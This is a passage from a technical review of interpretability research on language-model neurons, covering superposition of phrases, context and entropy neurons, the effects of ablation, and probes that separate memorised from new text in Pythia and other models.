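Each phrase may also involve more than three neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that each compound usually had one to five neurons with notably high scores and a long tail of others that still scored well. They suggest that the model benefits from using more neurons than a probe needs, because separating a phrase more widely from its competitors makes errors less likely in later layers. Silencing the three best neurons for a phrase might therefore leave much of the signal in place.

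High scores for many neurons could also mean that the phrase has no special relationship to individual neurons. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues retrained the probes on random mixtures of the neurons. Individual neurons predicted the compounds better than the mixtures did, so the model seems to spread phrases over particular neurons rather than arbitrary directions.

### Why phrases are suited to superposition

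Features that share neurons can interfere with each other. Suppose a combination of neurons has a total activation of 1 when phrase A is present and 0.4 when only phrase B is. If the two phrases never occur together, a cut-off at 0.5 removes the error. If they can, the total might be 1.4 when both are present, and later layers would have to map 1 and 1.4 to the same value and 0.4 to zero, which is much harder to do with a function like σ.

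Phrases of the same length never cause this second kind of interference, because only one of them can end at each position. For example, the same two tokens can't be both "social security" and "prime factors". Phrases also provide a clear signal, because a phrase is either present or not.

Unlike with a phrase, the model may have to gather many small clues before it can be confident that a text is French, and an interfering feature could look like weak evidence of French. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this is one reason a language might have its own neuron while a phrase does not.

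Rare features also interfere less with each other when superposed. If two unrelated features each occur on one token in 1,000, they coincide on only one token in a million. As features become rarer, the benefit of representing each one falls in proportion to its frequency, but the interference from such coincidences falls with the square of the frequency. By this argument, memorised passages should be very well suited to superposition, because any particular run of 32 tokens is extremely rare and two different runs of that length can't end at the same position.

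### Evidence from early layers

If early layers turn tokens into phrases, their neurons should show signs of superposition. In Pythia, the layer 0 MLP can't combine tokens into phrases because it runs in parallel with attention and receives only the current token. From layer 1 onwards, the MLP can combine the current token with information that attention has moved from earlier tokens.

To find out what superposition would look like in a model's weights, Gurnee and colleagues worked through an idealised case in which n mutually exclusive features share two dimensions. The features sit at equal angles around a circle of radius α. Each has a detector whose input vector is the feature's own position on the circle, with an offset b. When a feature is present, its own detector receives α² + b, and the detectors on either side receive α² cos(2π/n) + b. For the right detector to output 1 and all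 the others 0,

α² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/n))

b = −α² cos(2π/n)

When the number of features rises from five to 20, α increases from about 1.2 to 4.5 and b falls from about −0.45 to −19.4. The 20 features are so close together that the detectors need long input vectors to magnify the differences between features, and large negative offsets to cancel the signals from neighbouring ones.

Gurnee and colleagues then multiplied the length of each neuron's input vector by its offset, in every layer of all seven Pythia models. The early layers had the expected pattern, and the researchers concluded that the first quarter of the MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest. They describe this evidence as suggestive. A real layer doesn't have one detector for every feature, as the idealised case does, and something else could have produced the same weights.

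Voita and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, arguing that early layers deal with a limited number of simple patterns, so a large model has enough neurons to dedicate some to individual patterns. Both views could be right about different features, since there are tens of thousands of tokens but billions of possible pairs. It is harder to explain why most of the neurons in some early layers are dead, meaning they never seem to fire, if the model is so short of neurons that phrases have to share them.

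A more recent paper, *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026), supports the idea that early layers assemble words, though it studies whole layers rather than neurons. Busigin and Pinter took words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token and split them in two. They measured how closely the model's late-layer representation of the split word resembled that of the whole word. The resemblance was close for "po" + "or", for example, but poor for "err" + "or".

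These two splits share their second fragment. For thousands of such pairs, Busigin and Pinter copied the output of layer 1's attention from the successful split into the failed one. On average, this moved the failed split 53% of the way towards the successful word. When the pair shared its first fragment instead, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore seems to bring in the earlier fragment, and the MLP combines it with the current one. Busigin and Pinter found the same pattern in twelve models from eight families.

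Busigin and Pinter also scaled the MLP's output up and down and found that the quality of the result changed smoothly. They argue that this rules out the MLP retrieving discrete entries from a key-value memory. That conclusion seems too strong, because gradually shrinking a retrieved entry could also have a gradual effect.

The location of phrase detectors may depend on the model's type and size. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that in Mamba, a family of models without attention, phrase detection occurs mainly in early layers in small models and closer to the middle in larger ones.

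### From names to facts

A person's name is also a phrase, and recognising it can give a model access to facts about that person. Gurnee and colleagues probed activations on athletes' surnames for five kinds of athlete, but mostly found the general sport neurons mentioned earlier. A baseball neuron might fire on "George Brett", but that would not explain how the model knows that Brett played baseball.

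Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to answer this question neuron by neuron in *Fact Finding*. They gave the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football. They chose facts because they expected a model to store as many as possible and therefore to use superposition.

For a two-token name, attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the first name to the position of the surname. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then convert the pair into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport, and later attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt. The model therefore looks up the sport in these five MLPs, which have about 50,000 neurons in total.

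Nanda and colleagues found evidence against the hypothesis that certain neurons fire only when "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together, and directly output all the facts the model has stored about him. If the hypothesis were true, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Jordan. But when they replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on other athletes' names, the effects on one fact had little correlation with the effects on another. They also found that the later MLPs depended on the output of the earlier ones, so the lookup could not be a single step.

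They then considered a two-stage process. The first few MLPs would give each full name a code unrelated to the codes for similar names, and the next few would look up the sport for that code. Such codes would keep the model from concluding that anyone called Michael Duncan played basketball because Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan did. Some evidence supported this, as a substantial part of the vector for "Michael Jordan" was not accounted for by other Michaels and other Jordans. But the classifier's accuracy at predicting the sport already rose during the supposed coding stage, when the codes should have carried no information about it. The MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones from the start.

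The most interpretable neuron they describe is in layer 5. It fires more on baseball players than on other athletes, and its output affects the attention head that extracts the sport. It is not monosemantic, and on a wider range of text it often fires on other sport-related things.

Nanda and colleagues gave up after six or seven person-months of work. They concluded that the lookup may have no interpretable intermediate steps, since knowing one athlete's sport hardly helps in working out another's. Nanda later called the results fairly negative and recommended other approaches to interpretability. There may still have been something to find, because, as the team acknowledged, 1,500 facts are few compared with 50,000 neurons. But memorised text presents a similar difficulty, since a passage's opening does little to determine an arbitrary name or number later on.

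### Single neurons for famous names

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, report that some names do depend heavily on one neuron. They studied 200 well-known people, places and other entities in seven models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each entity, they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded activations at the last token of the name. After standardising each neuron's activation against 399 generic prompts, they scored it by

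S = (mean activation)² / (standard deviation)

A neuron scores highly if it responds strongly and consistently to an entity's name. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the top-scoring neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the entities. The neuron for Barack Obama usually still ranked first when the spelling or phrasing of his name varied.

Yona and colleagues then multiplied the Obama neuron's activation by −3. The model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.123, while its score for Trump barely changed, at 0.996. In similar tests, 131 of the 200 neurons had a substantial effect specific to their own entity.

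They also tried the reverse, replacing the name in a question with "X" and activating the entity's neuron at that position. On questions that the model could normally answer, a correct answer was among its five most probable next tokens 63.3% of the time. When they activated another entity's neuron instead, this happened 1.8% of the time.

This is the best evidence here against the idea that names are always spread over many polysemantic neurons, but it has several weaknesses. Multiplying an activation by −3 is a much stronger intervention than setting it to zero. If a neuron's activation is 2, zero ablation removes 2v from the residual stream, while multiplying by −3 makes the activation −6 and removes 8v. The experiment therefore shows that the neuron can disrupt recall, but not that recall would fail without it. For the reverse test, Yona and colleagues chose the activation strength separately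 for each entity, which they acknowledge could make the results look better.

The scoring method also doesn't require a neuron to be inactive on other text, so a high-scoring neuron could still respond to unrelated phrases. The causal evidence was weaker in the other six models.

A model would plausibly dedicate neurons to very famous names and use superposition for rarer ones, because interference does more harm to a feature that appears often. A software licence with thousands of copies in the training data might then have its own neurons, while a private email with a few copies would share neurons with other features. Nobody seems to have tested this directly for memorised passages.

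### Deleting a phrase that shares its neurons

In the "social security" example, silencing neurons A, B and C would stop the model from detecting the phrase. But suppose A also helps to detect 99 other phrases, each with its own two partner neurons and the same cut-off of 5. Without A, the sum for each of those phrases falls from 6 to 4, so the model misses them too. If B and C each help to detect another 99 phrases in the same way, silencing all three neurons to remove one phrase also stops the model from detecting 297 others.

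A real model probably has more redundancy than this, so deleting neurons would do less damage but also be less complete. Chang and colleagues' deletions in Pythia were similarly incomplete and also affected other memorised passages. A search that ranks neurons one at a time can therefore find the right neurons for a phrase even when none of them is safe to remove. A more precise edit would have to change how later layers respond to the combination of neurons, without changing the individual neurons.

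## Neurons active throughout a kind of text or almost everywhere

Some features, such as the text being in French, apply to a whole document rather than to the few tokens of a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues expected such features to have dedicated neurons. Knowing the language helps with almost every prediction in a document, so interference from other features would make many predictions worse.

### Context neurons in Pythia

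Gurnee and colleagues probed for three groups of nine features: the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of files from GitHub, and the part of the Pile that a document came from, such as patents or medical abstracts. They found neurons that fire almost exclusively in one context. Their main examples are a neuron for French, one for the programming language Go and one for US patents, and they show 21 others. Most of the context neurons are in the middle layers. The probes were least accurate on HTML and XML, probably because those files contain much ordinary prose.

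Similar neurons appear when researchers retrain a model from a different random start. In a 2024 study of GPT-2 models, Gurnee and colleagues found recurring neurons for medical text and for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America, and many that always fire on non-English text.

The 2023 study compared each context neuron's average activation on the same token in different contexts to find out what the neuron contributes. Many programming languages have a "return" keyword, but one neuron in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia fires on "return" only in Go code. The model starts with the same vector for "return" in every language, so it needs another signal to predict the next token, which might be "nil" in Go or "None" in Python. A context neuron can supply this signal by adding information about the language to the residual stream at that position. The same problem arises with the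 token "die", which is a verb in English and an article in German.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) provides some causal evidence that neurons help with disambiguation. It tested words with two meanings, such as "bank", in GPT-2. Ablating the neurons that responded to one meaning reduced the model's accuracy at distinguishing the meanings by 8 percentage points, from an average of 73%. Ablating neurons that responded to the word in either sense reduced it by less than one point. Ablating the neurons for the financial meaning also made the model worse at predicting sentences about financial institutions, but not sentences about river banks. These neurons respond to something much narrower than a language, so the experiment supports disambiguation as a general role but does not confirm it for the Go neuron.

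Context neurons don't match their contexts exactly. Many of the code neurons don't fire inside comments, which are written in ordinary language. The French neuron fires in other languages on French names and on words strongly associated with France. Both exceptions would make sense if the neurons responded to the kind of token likely to come next rather than the kind of document. The exceptions also affect what a search for memorised text will find. A software licence at the top of a Go file is a comment, so a Go neuron might be inactive throughout it, even though licences are among the texts that models typically memorise.

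A context neuron could also have a second function in kinds of text that nobody tested. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a model with 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Because the two kinds of text rarely occur together, later layers could use the context to distinguish the two features.

### One neuron in a small model and a large one

Gurnee and colleagues then ablated individual context neurons by fixing them at zero on every token, and measured the loss. This significantly worsened predictions in the neuron's own context and left other contexts nearly unaffected, but the effect depended heavily on model size. Ablating one neuron raised the loss on French passages by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter Pythia, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

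If the smaller model's loss on French were 3, an 8% rise would add 0.24 and reduce the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth. If the larger model's loss were 2, a 0.2% rise would add 0.004 and reduce that probability by less than 0.5%.

The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, and ablating one had an effect 40 times smaller. This is roughly what would happen if the larger model spread the same function across proportionally more neurons, but two measurements can't establish a rule.

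Neurons can be redundant, with several carrying much the same information. The 2024 study found many near-duplicate neurons within a single model, though most of them respond to particular words. It also found several neurons that lower the probability of the same group of tokens, such as years. These neurons fire more often when the next token is a year, which suggests that they respond when a year is plausible but uncertain. Gurnee and colleagues propose that the model combines many such neurons, each with partly independent errors, into a more reliable estimate. If so, removing any one of them should have little effect.

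*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tested redundancy more directly on a group of six neurons involved in using "an" before a vowel. The researchers ablated all the other MLP neurons in the six layers containing the group, except those that are always on. They then tried all 64 combinations of keeping and removing the six, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal. One neuron had a strong effect when it was the only member left, but removing it from the full group barely changed the predictions.

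However, redundancy varies a great deal between groups. In another group, which copies text from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from the model's normal predictions from 0.05 to 7.37, where zero means no change. So even when removing one neuron has little effect, removing the next may have a large one.

The other possible reason is feature splitting, in which a larger model replaces one broad neuron with several narrower ones. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a small model might have one neuron for all words in capital letters, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. A French neuron could split similarly. Splitting by type of word might explain the smaller effect, but splitting by topic probably would not, because the French text in the study all came from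 parliamentary proceedings.

If neurons are redundant, removing one does little harm anywhere unless the others are removed too, but if a feature has split, removing one neuron may do serious harm on a small part of the text. Average loss over a whole passage doesn't distinguish between these cases, because a 0.2% rise could come from slight harm throughout or from a 20% rise on 1% of the tokens, if those tokens began with average loss.

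The choice of neuron may also explain some of the difference. A one-neuron probe selects the neuron that best detects French, which may not be the one that matters most for predicting French text, so the probe may have missed a more important French neuron in the larger model. Also, not every context feature spreads out as models grow. The 2023 study found that some context features had a dedicated neuron only in larger models, and that programming languages became easier to detect with a few neurons as model size increased.

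### Ablating groups of context neurons

If a large model uses many neurons for a language, removing all of them should do much more damage than removing one. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports results consistent with this in two Llama models. The researchers identified neurons associated with a language in both normal and shuffled text, and set them to zero. In the 1-billion-parameter model, this raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on Hindi to nearly 2.8 times its normal value, which adds about 1 to the loss. The effects on Hindi and Chinese were stronger in the 8-billion-parameter model, the opposite of the trend for single neurons in Pythia. The difference between the two Llama models depends on how many neurons were removed from each, so it doesn't prove that larger models rely more on their language neurons.

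Studies differ on how much damage ablating a group of neurons does outside its target. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found that ablating the neurons for a language or culture mainly affected text from that language or culture, while ablating random neurons had a negligible effect. But *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) found large effects on other programming languages. Ablating neurons specific to C++ reduced Java performance by 35.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and by 23.6% in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

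Python and JavaScript gave less consistent results. Ablating Llama's Python neurons reduced its JavaScript performance by 77.6%, but ablating its JavaScript neurons improved its Python performance. In Qwen, ablating the Python neurons had a negligible effect on JavaScript. These experiments measured how well the models generated code, and one wrong token can break a program, so the percentages are probably larger than the changes in loss would be. Even so, neurons that seem specific to one language can matter a great deal for another.

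### How a neuron can summarise the surrounding text

A neuron works on one token position at a time, so it can respond to a whole document only if attention brings in information from earlier positions. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, explains how this happens in the first layer of GPT-2 Small.

Each layer contains several attention heads. At a given position, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, then adds up vectors from those positions in proportion to their weights. Gibson approximates the weight on position i, which holds token x_i, as

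weight_i = pos_i × content(x_i) / D

D = Σ_j pos_j × content(x_j)

Here pos_i is the weight the head would give to position i if every token were the same, and content(x_i) measures how strongly the head favours the token at that position. Dividing by D makes the weights sum to 1. It also makes the head hard to analyse, because changing any token changes D and therefore every weight.

Some heads avoid this problem because they spread their attention over hundreds of tokens, with only weak preferences between them. For these heads, D is an average over so many tokens that it hardly changes within a text. If the tokens were independent, the variance of D would be proportional to the sum of the squared pos_i values. This sum is 1 for a head that attends to one position and 1/500 for a head that attends equally to 500, so the standard deviation of D would be less than a twentieth as large in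 the second case.

Once D is treated as a constant, these heads' combined effect on a neuron's input becomes a simple sum:

effect ≈ Σ_i pos_i × c(x_i)

Each token in the vocabulary has a fixed contribution c, which is positive if the token makes the neuron more likely to fire and negative if less likely. Suppose the heads spread their attention evenly over 100 tokens, so each pos_i is 0.01, and the neuron has an offset of −0.5. If "favour", "whilst" and "London" each have a contribution of 30 and all other tokens have 0, one of these words adds 0.3 to the neuron's input, which is not enough to make it fire. All three add 0.9, so the neuron fires at every token while the three words remain within range.

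One of Gibson's neurons does something close to this. Its largest positive contributions come from tokens such as "UK", "favour", "centre" and "whilst", and its largest negative contributions from tokens such as "color", "center", "gotten" and "Texas". Gibson concludes that the neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The lists also include "Labour", "NHS", "GOP" and "baseball", so it may also respond to which country a text is about.

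Gibson found this neuron without searching for text that activates it. He took typical values of D from one ordinary passage, the calibration text, and calculated from the model's weights how much every token contributes to every first-layer neuron. He kept at least 100 neurons that were especially sensitive to surrounding tokens. The Commonwealth neuron hadn't fired on the calibration text. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religion and computer code.

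To check the approximation, Gibson compared it with the actual combined effect of six heads on 1,000 random web texts. The median correlation for the selected neurons was 0.9485, and the approximation typically missed about 14% of the variation. It was less accurate on the Bible, systematically underestimating the effect because of the text's unusual density of very common words such as "the". The check covered only the six heads' contribution, with the current token replaced by "the", so it doesn't measure how well the approximation predicts a neuron's full activation.

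The same analysis can't simply be applied to Pythia, which represents position differently. In Pythia, a head could attend more to one token than another at some positions and less at others, and Gibson's preliminary investigation did not rule this out. Pythia's first MLP receives information only about the current token, so any context neurons must be in later layers. They may combine the outputs of earlier neurons instead of adding up tokens directly.

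Gibson's sum also shows why a neuron of this kind could not store a passage by itself. The sum depends on which tokens are nearby and roughly how far away they are, but not on their exact order. Shuffling the words within each sentence of a memorised British newspaper article would barely change it. The neuron can help the model predict British spellings throughout the article, but it can't specify the next word.

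### A German neuron and the phrases that depend on it

Quirke and colleagues examined how later layers use a context neuron in the smallest Pythia model, which has six layers numbered from 0 to 5. The neuron, L3N669, is number 669 in layer 3. It distinguishes German from English with an F1 of up to 0.97 on an equal split, and fixing it at its average activation on English text raises the loss on German by over 10%.

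Part of this damage is direct. Quirke and colleagues listed common tokens in German and English parliamentary text and removed those shared by both languages, leaving 188 for each. The neuron's output vector strongly raises the logits of the German tokens and has almost no effect on the English ones, so it makes German words more likely whatever the sentence is about.

The rest of the damage comes indirectly, through phrase detectors in later layers. After the first two tokens of a common German trigram (a run of three tokens), these detectors raise the probability of the third, but only if L3N669 is active. For example, if the tokenizer split "Vorschlag" (proposal) into "Vor", "schl" and "ag", a detector might raise the probability of "ag" after "Vor" and "schl". The invented numbers below show how such a detector could work.

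| Situation | Input from the phrase | Input from the German neuron | Offset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German text, right phrase | 4 | 3 | −5 | 2 |
| German text, different phrase | 0 | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| English text with a similar run of tokens | 4 | 0 | −5 | −1 |
| German text, right phrase, German neuron ablated | 4 | 0 | −5 | −1 |

The detector fires only when the total is above zero, which requires both the phrase and the German neuron. After the ablation, the phrase still adds to the total but cannot raise it above zero on its own. In the real model, each detector is not a single neuron, and Quirke and colleagues note that the phrases do not correspond to individual neurons in the later layers.

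They selected phrases that depended on L3N669 by searching for tokens that the model normally predicted well but predicted much worse after the ablation, mostly through indirect effects. To confirm that three tokens were enough, they placed each trigram after 20 tokens chosen at random from the 100 most common in German, and kept the trigrams that still worked. The final set of 189 trigrams shows that some German phrases depend heavily on the neuron, but not how many do.

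The test also separates these trigrams from memorised documents, whose recall depends on their openings. The model completes the trigrams even after a jumble of unrelated German words, which suggests that it learned them as common parts of the language.

### When the phrases came to depend on the neuron

Quirke and colleagues repeated the measurements on checkpoints from throughout training. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints more often at the start, so checkpoint 10 falls within the first 1% of training.

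| Checkpoint | Development |
|---|---|
| Around 10 | The model learns almost all the trigrams, along with most of its general ability in English and German |
| 10 to 15 | Most of the 229 neurons that detect German accurately at some point lose their accuracy |
| 13 | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.90 |
| 20 | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German text by 0.4% |
| 30 | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.97, while ablating it has had a negligible effect on the trigrams up to about this point |
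| 100 | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German text by over 10% |

The model could therefore predict the trigrams long before its predictions depended on the German neuron. This dependence then grew gradually until ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on the trigrams, while the model's performance with the neuron intact improved only slightly.

This is puzzling, because training normally favours changes that improve predictions. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the dependence reduces interference. Because phrase detectors share neurons, English text can partly activate a detector for a German phrase, and requiring the German neuron to be active would prevent this. In the table of invented inputs, a detector without the German neuron would need an offset closer to zero, and the English text would then set it off. They did not test this explanation, and they don't know why so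 many accurate German neurons appeared early, had little effect on predictions and then mostly disappeared. These early changes happened while the learning rate (the size of each training update) was still rising, so the sudden burst of learning might be a product of Pythia's training schedule.

This history means that the neurons a memorised phrase depends on can change even when the model's predictions hardly do. Ablating L3N669 at checkpoint 20 would have suggested that it had almost nothing to do with the trigrams, while ablating it at checkpoint 100 would have ranked it among their most important neurons. Neither result would show where the model first learned the phrases.

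### Neurons that adjust confidence on all kinds of text

Some neurons have a role that isn't tied to any kind of text. The best-studied are the entropy neurons, which adjust the model's confidence. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

In the earlier example with two leading tokens, the first token's probability fell from 0.88 to 0.73, which raised the entropy from 0.37 to 0.58.

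Lower confidence protects the model from large losses when it is wrong. If the leading token in the example is correct, reducing its probability to 0.73 adds 0.19 to the loss. If the other token is correct, its probability rises from 0.12 to 0.27, which reduces the loss by 0.81. Lower confidence therefore reduces the average loss if the leading token is wrong more than about 19% of the time.

Stolfo and colleagues observed this trade-off in a strong entropy neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. The neuron slightly increased the loss when the model's prediction was right, but prevented some very large losses when the model was confidently wrong. In one web text, the model read "Mes" and confidently predicted "otherapy", to make "Mesotherapy". The writer had misspelled the word, so the next token was "other". The neuron was active there and reduced the loss.

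In a 2024 study, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 Medium that raised entropy and another, with nearly the opposite output vector, that lowered it. They identified these effects by fixing the neurons' activations at chosen values. Increasing the first neuron's activation sometimes lowered entropy instead.

Stolfo and colleagues also discovered token frequency neurons, which move a model's predictions towards or away from how common each token is in general. Predicting common tokens is a sensible default when a model has little idea what comes next. On average, however, the 410-million-parameter Pythia gives common tokens even more probability than their frequency justifies. One of these neurons, in its last layer, corrects this bias by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones, which brings the predictions closer to the general frequencies.

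The 2024 study also found a group of neurons that control attention by making an attention head focus on the first token of the input. The vector a head receives from that token is usually very small, so focusing on it effectively switches the head off. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating one such neuron in layer 4 increased the output of a head in layer 5.

Neurons with such general roles can still respond differently to text that the model can predict very well. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each immediately repeated, so that it could copy the second half of the input from the first. The model's loss and entropy fell sharply in the repeated half, and the average activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. When the researchers stopped one of these neurons from rising above its first-half average activation, entropy in the second half fell by up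 to a further 70%, so the neuron had evidently been limiting the model's confidence while it copied.

Copying from the prompt is different from reciting training data, and Stolfo and colleagues did not test recitation. But a model is also very confident when it recites, so an entropy neuron could easily behave differently on memorised and new text. A search based on activations might therefore label it a "memorisation neuron", even though it stores nothing from any passage.

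### What silencing these neurons would do to a passage

If a developer silenced L3N669 to make the smallest Pythia forget a memorised German passage, the model would probably recite the passage less accurately. The passage contains common German words, which the neuron promotes directly, and probably some phrases whose detectors need the neuron to be active. This is a prediction, because Quirke and colleagues tested common phrases rather than memorised documents.

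The usual test of memorisation, an exact match on 32 tokens, would make this look like a success. If each token independently had a 95% chance of being correct after the ablation, all 32 would be correct only 0.95³² = 19% of the time. The passage would count as forgotten in about four cases out of five, although the ablation had removed nothing specific to it and would damage every other German text similarly. A check on English text would probably not reveal this damage, because context neurons have little effect outside their own context. The developer would have to compare the passage with unfamiliar German text of the same style.

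Silencing an entropy neuron could mislead the developer in a different way. It would change the probability of the passage but mostly preserve the ranking of tokens, so a model that always chooses the most probable token would go on reciting much the same text.

In a larger model, silencing one context neuron might have little effect on the passage or the language, judging by the 0.2% result for French. Silencing enough of them to disrupt the passage could cause much wider damage, perhaps to other languages too, as happened to Java when researchers removed the neurons for C++.

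## Activity that separates memorised from new text

If a model's internal state differs between reciting and composing, some neurons should behave differently on memorised and new text. Slonski's study of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia is the most direct search for such neurons, and it reports almost perfect accuracy at telling the two apart. It is less clear what the neurons detect, because memorised text also tends to be familiar in style and easy to predict.

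### Ranking neurons by how well they separate the two kinds of text

Slonski collected 100 passages from sources such as speeches, the Bible, licences and nursery rhymes, keeping those whose tokens the model predicted correctly with very high confidence. Slonski matched each with a hard negative, an unfamiliar passage of the same kind, such as a little-known speech of similar style and length.

Slonski then labelled 10,000 tokens by hand, half of them memorised, with no more than 100 from any one passage. Slonski left out any part of a passage that the model didn't know. Every token of a word except the last was also left out, because predicting "ffe" after "gira" only requires knowing how to spell the word.

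Slonski ranked the neurons by Cohen's d, where s is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

s = √( ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) )

M₁ and M₂ are the neuron's average activations on memorised and new tokens, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tokens. If a neuron averages −3 on memorised tokens and 1 on new ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, d is −4. The sign shows only which group has the higher average.

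Slonski counted a d of at least 1 as effective separation, which is a lenient threshold. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a neuron with a d of 1 classifies only 69% of tokens correctly at the best cut-off, and 99% accuracy requires a d of about 4.7. Many neurons met the lenient threshold, and the share that did was higher among MLP neurons than among any other type of activation in the model.

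The best of them, neuron 6181 in layer 10, separated the two groups with 99% accuracy. Slonski appears to have measured this accuracy on the same tokens used to rank the neurons, which came from only about 200 passages. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a clean split, even with roughly 131,000 MLP neurons in the model, but it could result from an unnoticed difference between the famous passages and their partners.

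Neuron 6181 has low values on memorised text. In Slonski's comparison of two speeches, the scale runs from −6 for memorised text to 2 for new text, with the cut-off at −1.3. Pythia's activation function σ never produces a value below about −0.17, so these values must come from before σ is applied. After σ, everything below the cut-off is close to zero, so the neuron adds very little to the residual stream while the model reproduces memorised text.

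### Two million labels from one neuron

Slonski next trained probes, which needed far more labelled text than one person could produce, so Slonski used another neuron in layer 10, number 1857, to label the text. Some neurons that separated the two groups responded to certainty in general. To rule these out, Slonski also tested the candidate neurons on repeated text, factual recall and simple patterns, all labelled as not memorised.

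Slonski ran 200,000 documents (about 400 million tokens) from SlimPajama, a public text collection, through the model. Tokens counted as memorised if neuron 1857 stayed on the memorised side of its cut-off for at least ten tokens in a row, and as new if it stayed on the other side for at least ten. This produced a million tokens of each kind. Probes trained on these tokens reached 99.9% accuracy and were already very accurate at layer 3.

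The 99.9% accuracy measures how well the probes agree with neuron 1857 on clear-cut stretches of text. If the neuron wrongly marks a disclaimer as memorised, a probe that does the same is counted as correct. Slonski acknowledged that the memorised and new tokens also came from different kinds of document, and retested the probes on matched passages. Accuracy stayed near 100%, which is better evidence than the first result. But the procedure did not check the passages against Pythia's training data, even though the data are public, so a passage could count as memorised simply because the model predicted it well.

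Slonski looked for errors by reading 1,000 sequences that the probe classed as memorised despite an average loss above 2, which corresponds to a typical probability below 14% for the correct token.

| Type of sequence | Share |
|---|---|
| Mostly memorised, with a few badly predicted tokens, such as names in a template | 79.2% |
| Calls to action, such as "Click here to…" | 10.6% |
| Short disclaimers | 7.4% |
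| Unexplained | 2.8% |

Slonski considers the calls to action and disclaimers genuine errors. The shares apply only to this unusual group, so they don't give an overall error rate. The original neurons had misclassified the same sequences, so the errors came from the labels, not from training the probes.

To reduce these errors, Slonski trained a second probe with graded labels for the memorised tokens:

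label = (1 − min(loss, 2)/2)²

A memorised token with a loss of 0.2 gets a label of 0.81, one with a loss of 1 gets 0.25, and one with a loss of 2 or more gets 0. With these labels, the probe's average score fell from 0.91 to 0.27 on the misclassified tokens, but only from 0.94 to 0.82 on correctly classified memorised tokens. However, the new labels depend directly on how well the model predicts each token, so it is even harder to tell whether this probe detects memorisation or just successful prediction.

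### Memorised, familiar or confident

Slonski also altered the text around speeches and measured how the probe's score changed. The scores below run from 0 (new) to 100 (memorised) and cover roughly the first 20 tokens of each speech.

| Speech and context | Layer 0 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New speech | 53.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| New, after "Here is a passage from the Bible" | 85.9 | 8.7 | 2.2 |
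| New, after five other new speeches | 44.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| New, after five memorised speeches | 87.5 | 52.0 | 25.1 |
| Memorised speech | 64.2 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Memorised, after five versions reworded with synonyms | 61.3 | 50.4 | 47.2 |
| Memorised, after five exact copies | 60.4 | 37.6 | 40.8 |

Putting five memorised speeches before a new one raised the new speech's score to 25.1 in the last layer, although the model had no memory of that speech and its predictions hardly changed. Five new speeches had no such effect, so neither input length nor genre can explain the rise. The score usually fell to zero after the opening tokens. The signal at the start of a passage therefore partly reflects an expectation set by the preceding text.

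The signal also reflects more than confidence. After reading five copies of a speech, a model can copy the next one with near certainty, yet the memorisation score fell by more than half, while the score from a similar probe for repetition rose to 100. Slonski also inserted a full stop between every two words of memorised passages. This badly damaged the model's predictions, but the probe still detected the passages as memorised. In one case, a single full stop before the last word of "tears and blood" cut the probability of "blood" from 100% to 50%, and "sweat" received the other 50%. The full-stop result is more convincing evidence than the result for exact copies, which partly follows from the method because Slonski chose the labelling neuron for its ability to treat repetition as not memorised.

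Familiarity is much harder to rule out. Disclaimers and calls to action exist in many near-identical versions, so a detector of common wording would flag them whether or not the model could recite any particular one. Nearly all of the 100 memorised passages were also famous or standard texts. The signal could therefore indicate that a passage resembles text that appeared very often in training, which would be true of almost everything Slonski counted as memorised. A memorised private email that appeared only a few times might not produce the signal, even though it is the kind of text a developer would most want to find.

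A stronger test needs text whose place in the training data is known. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, compare a model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the text:

ω_t = log p_model(x_t) − log p_reference(x_t)

Both probabilities are for the correct token x_t, given the tokens before it. In the paper's example, a training document contains "Alice's phone number is" followed by a number. Both models confidently predict "is", so ω is near zero for that token. Only the model trained on the document predicts the digits, so ω is high on those tokens even if the two models are equally fluent.

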